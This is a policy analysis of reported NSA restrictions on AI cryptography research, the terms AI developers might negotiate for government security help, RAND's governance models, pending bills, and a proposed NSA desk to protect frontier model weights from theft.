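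The government issued two notices on 2 December that differed in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal bodies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be true if the danger is serious but still some way off. Outsiders cannot check that without knowing which algorithms are weak.

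### The reported pause and the NSA's reply

The claim that officials restricted research has much weaker support than the findings. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 3 December *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Three days later, VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

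In a Reuters story the same weekend, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google had practically stopped in November, and one of the two said Anthropic had been waiting since October. They also said the NSA was considering rules that would require staff to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, make developers limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, and give the NSA the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

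In *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Constantin (2026) traces how these reports followed one another within a week. They may not be independent confirmations, because the same few people may have talked to more than one outlet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about such research, which is consistent with the reports but does not confirm them.

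On 8 December the NSA replied in a statement to Lotz that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that working with developers allowed American technology to be "developed at full speed with confidence". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause. It also did not immediately answer Satter's request for further comment. The NSA may have meant to deny the reports completely, but its statement would also be true if developers had stopped one kind of research and continued the rest of their work.

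### Whether to restrict code-breaking research

Poor security at AI companies was one reported reason for a pause. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. A spy service that learned to break a common cipher could also read messages it had already intercepted and stored, which no later repair would protect. A government that cannot rely on developers to keep a dangerous result secret may prefer that they don't produce it.

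Critics reply that others will find the same results. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts say controls would harm national security. The US government tried and failed to control strong encryption in the 1990s, but many people already had the software it was trying to contain.

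Waiting does more harm when competitors are close behind. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. Suppose the same lead exists in cryptography, a 60-day pause cuts it to 30 days, and a theft would eliminate it. If *p* is the chance of a theft without the pause, the expected lead without the pause is 90 × (1 − *p*) days, so pausing preserves more of the lead only if *p* is above two-thirds. But a stolen method for reading bank traffic could do so much damage that a far smaller chance of theft would justify waiting. Better security at the developers would reduce *p*, so helping them protect the research is an alternative to stopping it.

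A clearance rule would be especially difficult for the example company, because it has non-citizen researchers and no sponsor for a facility clearance. Unless the NSA also offered a way to get clearances, the rule would end this research at any company without government work. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers feared that officials would classify the cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

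The first-look proposal raises the old conflict between the NSA's two jobs, spying and defence, because the agency could exploit a weakness before defenders heard of it. In December, it urged a rapid move to unaffected standards, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. That is some evidence that it would not delay warnings for the sake of spying, because the weaknesses will become less useful to American spies too if organisations follow the advice. But nobody outside the small group that knows the algorithms can tell whether the warning covered everything the NSA had learned.

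### Arguments for combining or separating the roles

Combining the roles has practical advantages. No civilian agency has code-breakers comparable to the NSA's. VandeHei goes further, calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an encryption emergency, but this is too strong for model testing, since CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations. An NSA analyst who discovers that a model is unusually good at hacking can also warn colleagues the same day that its weights need better protection. If testers and defenders work for different agencies, they may first need an agreement on who can read what. Each extra agency that holds a list of the company's weaknesses also gives foreign spies another place to steal it.

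The main argument for separating security help from these other roles is that companies reveal more to someone who cannot punish them. A developer that hides an unguarded backup gets worse advice, and the agency gets a misleading picture of how secure the industry is. Candour matters more in the months before a theft, when an inspection could still prevent it. During a theft, the company needs help anyway and has less to hide, and speed matters most.

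Competition is another reason. A security firm chosen as a trusted partner could sell protection against a new model's attacks before its competitors had seen the model. The NSA might also learn an unpublished method from one developer and unintentionally reveal it while advising another, because an expert may remember a good solution but forget where it came from.

Secrecy makes it hard to hold a combined agency to account. If the NSA approved a large contractor's model in ten days and held the example company's for 30, the delay might reflect a real danger or a wish to help the contractor. The criteria are classified, so neither the company nor most of Congress could check. Members of the intelligence committees could ask questions, but they would need staff who understand the tests. The next section compares institutions that might divide the work differently. For now, a developer that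 wants help has to protect itself through the terms it negotiates.

### Terms to settle before sharing weaknesses

The June order already makes early access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual property protections, and to limits on use. Ropes & Gray notes that the details still have to be negotiated and advises developers to examine them closely before joining. The example company could ask for similar terms in any agreement about its own security.

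| Concern | Possible term | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Findings influence a purchase or a model's release | Officials may use them only to improve the company's security | Officials may have to act on an urgent danger, and cannot forget what they have read |
| Testers or buyers see the findings | A named list of readers who do neither job, and a log of every access | The same senior officials may supervise all the teams |
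| The agency finds a flaw in another firm's product | It tells the maker within 30 days | It may refuse to give up the option of using the flaw |
| A competitor learns training methods | Reports leave the methods out, and staff do not advise a competitor for a year | There may be too few experts to rotate |
| Help stops during a dispute | The agency gives 90 days' notice and hands over its findings | A waiver or contract may end sooner |

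Separate teams may be the hardest of these to get from the NSA. The agency merged its defensive and spying branches in 2016, and in 2019 it set up a cybersecurity directorate meant to unite foreign intelligence with cyber defence. Its defenders are useful partly because they see what its spies collect. A workable rule would let the team helping the company receive intelligence from the spies but bar it from telling them about the company's weaknesses. The agency's inspector general could check the access log once a year and report any breach of the rule to the company and to Congress.

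The company should put the terms in a signed agreement, because neither the executive order nor NSPM-11 gives it rights it could enforce in court. Even a contract may be hard to enforce when the work is secret. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court declined to decide part of a contract dispute over a stealth aircraft because the evidence would have exposed state secrets. The agreement could therefore name an arbitrator with a security clearance and let the company stop cooperating immediately if officials misuse its information.

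While the 2015 information-sharing act remains in force, it gives companies some protection against regulators without their having to negotiate for it, but it does not stop agencies from choosing a different supplier because of what a company shares.

The security lead can also limit the information an agency could misuse. The company could send the hostile address from the 8 December theft immediately, since it reveals little about the company. It could describe weaknesses after fixing them, and have a private firm look for unfixed ones. If it needs advice on an unfixed weakness, it could ask a general question, such as whether a leading intelligence service could defeat a certain type of lock, without saying which door the lock is on. The company should share a full network map only after the agreement is signed, so it should start negotiating the agreement before a theft occurs.

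## Designing a clearer security partnership

Any terms the example company negotiates with the NSA would protect only that company, and only until the agreement ends. A general scheme could settle in advance who qualifies for help, what they receive and how officials may use what they learn. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares four ways to organise such a scheme. The study draws on a review of existing US security rules for chemical plants, power grids, hospitals, card payments and other fields, and on interviews with 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity.

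Few of the 17 worked at AI developers, and little public data existed on how secure the regulated companies were. The study is therefore better evidence about which rules companies follow than about which rules keep attackers out.

### RAND's four models

| Model | Precedent | Enforcement | RAND's rating of the security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards for high-risk developers | Rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors | Fines, a halt to training, public naming | High |
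| Authorisation of developers for federal use | FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies | Loss of permission to serve agencies | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Payment card rules and early power grid standards | Loss of the certificate, public naming | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with closer government help | NSA services for military suppliers, ISACs | None | Low |

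Under government-enforced standards, Congress would make CAISI a regulator that sorts developers by the computing power they use in training. Those above 10^26 operations would have to plan for attacks by states, report incidents within 72 hours and let NSA or CISA teams test their networks. A developer with a critical weakness might get 30 days to fix it. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with $2 billion in revenue would reach its $40 million cap after six days, and after that only the regulator's power to halt training would give it further reason to act quickly.

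The most likely failure is that the rules go out of date. Officials left the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and AI changes much faster. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take an eighth as many in two years. Its developer would then fall into a tier that requires only baseline measures, although the model would be just as useful to a thief. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or judge models by what they can do.

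The White House budget office could require authorisation for federal use through purchasing rules, without a new law. An accredited assessor would check a developer's security before agencies could use its models. The required level would rise with the sensitivity of the data, from SL3 or below for personnel records to SL5 for secret intelligence. Developers cannot yet reach SL5, so officials who applied the top tier strictly would have no frontier models for classified work, and they would probably grant exceptions. Similarly, slow FedRAMP approvals led some agencies to use cloud services that had not been approved. The example company could ignore the scheme because it sells nothing to agencies.

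A consortium would know better than a regulator which measures engineers can tolerate. Its members would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified developers, while government officials attended without a vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. The power industry tried voluntary standards for years, and some companies did not follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Card companies have more leverage, because a shop that cannot take cards loses sales. An AI consortium could withhold little except its certificate, which many customers would never ask to see. A certificate can also be wrong. Researchers found that shops with serious weaknesses passed checks against the card rules because some scanning tools missed known flaws.

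Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 already permits roughly this kind of self-regulation with closer government help. NIST would write standards, and developers could ask for warnings, test attacks and staff checks. The main risk is that companies overestimate their own security. The Pentagon used to let its contractors vouch for their own security, and when it audited a sample in 2019, it found that some didn't require a second proof of identity for logins. The help may also not be what companies need. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that agencies send too many technical details that companies can get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend.

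Mitch and colleagues do not recommend a single approach, because the choice depends on how much harm a stolen AI model could do. Officials could also combine the approaches by starting with voluntary help and adding legal duties once they learn which measures work.

### What the field's experts ranked highest

The 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues offers some evidence about which kinds of help to start with. They invited 30 experts to early interviews and spoke to five. They then held a workshop at which 14 people, half of them from industry, scored the importance of possible projects. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. The agenda calculates cost-effectiveness as

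*importance* / (*effort* × (*existing efforts* + 1)),

so a project scores lower if it is difficult or if others are already working on it.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence with developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| A body for exchanging information, such as an ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
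| Protocols for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |
| Government background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 |

The published rankings make information sharing look better than these scores do because they merge three projects into one. The merged project ranks second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Its high importance comes from government intelligence, and its high cost-effectiveness comes from protocols for reporting incidents, which scored about four times as well as government intelligence on cost-effectiveness. The agenda therefore does not show that getting secret warnings to developers is cost-effective. Vetting ranked eleventh in cost-effectiveness and entered the top ten only because the merger freed a place. The experts also disagreed more about the importance of vetting than about that of most other projects.

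Small differences in the scores mean little. The researchers converted marks of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the average would rise by about 6.4 points if one of 14 participants changed a 4 to a 5. Two such changes would put partnerships above intelligence sharing. The researchers found participants mainly through professional networks, and nobody could count secret or unpublished efforts.

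Staff of Irregular, the testing firm with a commercial interest in the agenda, helped design the interviews and the workshop. The firm could also gain from the partnerships in the table. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and several other priorities concern that kind of monitoring. The workshop participants set the importance scores, so these interests are not enough to dismiss the scores, but they are a reason to want scores from a second panel chosen by someone else.

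### A joint project with allies

In 2024, Belfield proposed a much larger partnership, in which the United States and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would build a computing site in the United States with private companies. US security agencies would protect its buildings, networks and staff. The partners would begin with a single training run. If it went well, they would buy the next generation of chips, and other frontier projects would gradually join. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a time, but rivals would not face a ban. Eventually the partners might show hostile states some evidence of what they were doing, to make a conflict less likely.

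Belfield compares this option with separate company projects and with a purely national project, and ranks it first on five of seven qualities, including legitimacy and safety. The option ranks second on security, because a national project could be stricter about whom it lets in, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgement, offered as a contribution to a debate.

The example company would have less to guard, because its largest training runs would move to the joint site. But it would have to trust its partners with its methods, and Belfield expects intrusive vetting and windowless rooms to hurt recruitment and slow research. The partners would also have to decide whether to use the finished model remotely or take copies home. If eight countries each kept a copy, and each copy had a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would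 be about 15 per cent. Remote access would avoid this. However, allies that lost access to Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026 might insist on their own copies.

### What the bills of late 2026 would change

Congress is considering several bills on frontier AI, but they focus more on dangerous models than on model theft. "The strongest AI bills yet", a December 2026 article in the AI policy news site *Transformer*, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none appears to give developers a right to warnings, staff checks or test attacks on their own networks.

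The SAFE AI Act would probably affect security the most. This discussion draft seems to be the bill outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice an unguarded backup months before a yearly inspection. But each evaluator with access to the systems would be another possible insider threat, and staff may speak less freely near someone who reports to a regulator. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That probably excludes deliberate misuse of a stolen model, so the company would still not bear most of the harm from a theft. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest.

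Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A thief can copy the weights as soon as training ends, so approval at release would come too late to prevent that theft unless the regulator also asked about security during training.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the example company could still choose its own security level. The revision leaves stronger state laws in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. That might have suspended California's rule that large developers publish how they protect their model weights.

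In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay would make security more important, because a thief who copied the model on the first day could use it this way while its developer waited.

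*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is the proposal closest to supplying the missing benchmark. Under its plan, NIST, the national laboratories and several agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with required safeguards, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear sites. Examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, as Pentagon inspectors do in weapons factories. If the agencies included protection against theft, the security lead would know which level to aim for. Six months looks optimistic, though, given NIST's pace on its Cyber AI Profile.

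### A worked design for the example company

A workable scheme could combine the voluntary help in RAND's fourth model with duties that a company accepts when it joins. The numbers in this design are illustrative.

The company's single contact point would be a 12-person desk at the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, staffed at all hours. The company's security lead would make one call, and the desk would bring in the FBI and CISA. The company would still send technical details through CISA's own channel, because its legal protection depends on that. Mitch and colleagues also recommend a single lead agency, and suggest that CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than CAISI. CSET proposed the Frontier Model Forum as a contact point, but that would help only its six members. Because the NSA also tests models, the desk's staff would not be allowed to work on tests or purchases.

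Any US developer could join the partnership if the agencies estimated that theft of its best model could cause more than $1 billion in harm, or that its unpublished methods would save a foreign rival a year of work. Its revenue and defence contracts would not matter. The company would have to make one executive responsible for security, reach SL2 before joining and SL3 within 12 months, and accept a simulated theft attempt every year.

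| Level the company is working towards | Services | Does existing law allow them? |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Internet scans, scripts for drills and unclassified briefings, for members and non-members alike | Yes, though some developers may fall outside CISA's usual groups |
| SL3 | Warnings with a time limit, a joint exercise and a six-week test theft each year | Probably, with the company's consent and money from Congress |
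| SL4 | Longer tests based on secret knowledge of real attackers, and tailored staff checks | Tests probably; staff checks would be safer with a new law |
| SL5 | Space at a secure pilot site and joint research on hardware | Research yes, with funding; private use of a site may need a new law |

In the joint exercise, known as purple teaming, government testers attack while the company's defenders watch and ask questions. Mitch and colleagues recommend starting with this exercise because a developer may hesitate to let unseen government hackers into its network. The test theft would follow once the two sides had worked together.

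When analysts concluded that hackers were targeting a particular developer, the desk would have five days to warn it. If the desk could not warn the developer safely, a senior official would have to record the reason and review it every week. US intelligence agencies already have a duty to warn people of threats to kill or kidnap them, with similar exceptions. In the earlier example of a delayed warning, a five-day limit would cut the total delay from 38 days to 21, and the share of hostile server addresses still in use would rise from 15 to 35 per cent. Officials could adopt the limit by directive, but the developer could not enforce it in court.

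Six of the company's employees, all US citizens, would hold clearances and read classified reports at the nearest FBI office, so the company would not need a secure room. The NSA would have to sponsor the company under the narrow exception for a single agreement. If the agency's lawyers thought the exception did not cover this arrangement, Congress would have to create a new route.

Each developer would pay for its own repairs, and the government would pay for the desk and two test teams of eight. At $300,000 a person, the 28 staff would cost $8.4 million a year, or $1.4 million for each of six developers. If a theft would cause $2.4 billion in total harm, cutting each developer's yearly chance of theft by about 0.06 percentage points would avoid enough harm to match the public cost. SL5 would cost far more and need separate funding. Kertai and Castro's *Federal Government Should Partner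 With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* proposes a one-time federal credit of $500 million for a different purpose, finding and fixing flaws in critical or widely used systems. A fiftieth of that sum would fund this scheme for more than a year.

Officials could use what they learned only to protect developers, except when someone's life was in immediate danger. The desk would log every access and delete raw data after a year. A contract could include these promises now, but only a law could reliably stop another agency from demanding the data.

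An outside auditor would examine both the company and the desk each year. The auditor could not have sold the company testing or advice in the previous three years. A joint board of officials and developers would choose the auditor and publish a summary. Gekker and colleagues suggest such a board to keep either side from dominating. The auditor would need a security clearance to see the desk's records, so few candidates would qualify.

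Either side could leave with 90 days' notice, after which the agency would hand over its findings and delete its copies. If the company missed its SL3 deadline, it would have 90 days to catch up before it lost the exercises and staff checks. It would still receive warnings, since cutting them off would punish the public for the company's mistake. Warnings should also continue during a dispute with the Pentagon, although that might require changing NSPM-11.

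### Who might capture the scheme, and who might be left out

Large developers would have the most staff to send to meetings and the most to gain from shaping the standards. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put the company's business interests above its safety concerns. *The Next Web* reported in October that Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws.

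The design could limit this influence by giving developers at most a third of the board's seats, giving each company one vote regardless of size, and publishing the votes. Large firms would still supply most of the expertise, because few other organisations employ people who have protected a frontier model.

A start-up with 20 staff might never reach SL3. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees already report that Pentagon security rules keep them out of defence work, according to Mitch and colleagues. That is why the SL2 services would be open to everyone and entry would depend on the harm a company's models could cause, not on its revenue. A start-up that built a very dangerous model would qualify but might not be able to afford SL3. The government could lend it space at a secure site for that model, which would cost less than helping every small company rebuild its offices.

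Developers that release their weights have less to fear from theft, but they still need some protection. A thief who stole the weights before release could use the model before anyone else had prepared for it. A saboteur could also plant a hidden instruction that every later user would download. The desk could offer these developers checks against tampering and help with protecting their training methods. It should not require members to keep their weights secret, because that would turn a security service into a ban on open models.

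Some developers with poor security will not apply to a voluntary scheme. If the test thefts showed after two years that SL3 was practical, Congress could make it compulsory for the most dangerous models and use the scheme's tests to check compliance. Companies that had joined early would have a head start, which might persuade some to apply now.

### Secrecy, staff and the next president

Secrecy can hide mistakes as well as defences. Belfield notes that secrecy helped produce the Cold War's "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares, in which American officials overestimated Soviet forces. An NSA desk might likewise overstate a threat, and developers without access to the evidence could not correct it. Two or three cleared experts from outside government could review its main assessments each year. The published summary would have to leave out company names, though readers could often still guess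 which of the six members had failed a test. Delaying publication by three months would at least give that company time to fix the problem.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. An agency can lose staff even as its work grows. The federal office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. In this design, each test theft would take a team about 12 weeks, including preparation, a return visit and the report. Two teams could complete eight a year, enough for six companies. If a third of the testers left, only one full team would remain, and each company would wait 18 months for a test. The desk should admit only as many companies as it can test, starting with those whose models could do the most harm. Private testers could fill some gaps.

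A new president could end the scheme as quickly as the White House replaced NSM-25. A five-year agreement would make that harder, and a law that includes funding would make it harder still. Gekker and colleagues recommend bipartisan support and multiyear funding commitments, but Congress has struggled to renew even the 2015 information-sharing act for more than a few months at a time. The company should therefore rely on the desk only for what it could replace within the 90-day notice period.

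### How an outsider could tell whether it works

A year without a reported theft would be weak evidence that the scheme works. If each of six developers independently had a 10 per cent chance of theft each year, the chance of a year with no thefts would be 53 per cent. If the scheme halved each developer's risk, that chance would rise only to 74 per cent. Many thefts would also go unnoticed. The auditor should instead publish results that change more quickly.

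| Measure after one year | Target | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Median time between identifying a target and warning the developer | Five days or less | Analysts delay their formal conclusion |
| Warnings that led a company to change something | At least a third | Companies report trivial changes |
| Time taken to notice the testers on their return visit | Half as long as on the first | Testers repeat an attack the company already knows |
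| Critical weaknesses repaired within 30 days | 90 per cent | Testers call fewer weaknesses critical |
| Members without a defence contract | At least two of six | The desk admits them but gives them little help |
| Uses of shared data to test, buy or block models | None | Officials leave uses out of the log |

The auditor could catch some of this by interviewing analysts and tracing a few randomly chosen warnings from the first report to the company's response. A former employee of an AI developer might be better at spotting trivial changes than a general accountant.

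Companies that improve after the first visit might have improved without the government's help. For comparison, the desk could start with three of the six developers, chosen by lot, and test all six before adding the other three six months later. Groups of three are too small for firm statistics, but it would be informative if all three early members noticed the testers within hours and none of the others did.

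The board should also decide in advance what would count as failure. It might agree to close the desk if fewer than four developers joined, or if most members took as long to notice the testers on the return visit as on the first. The money could then go to grants for private testing, and the NSA could continue to send warnings through the FBI.
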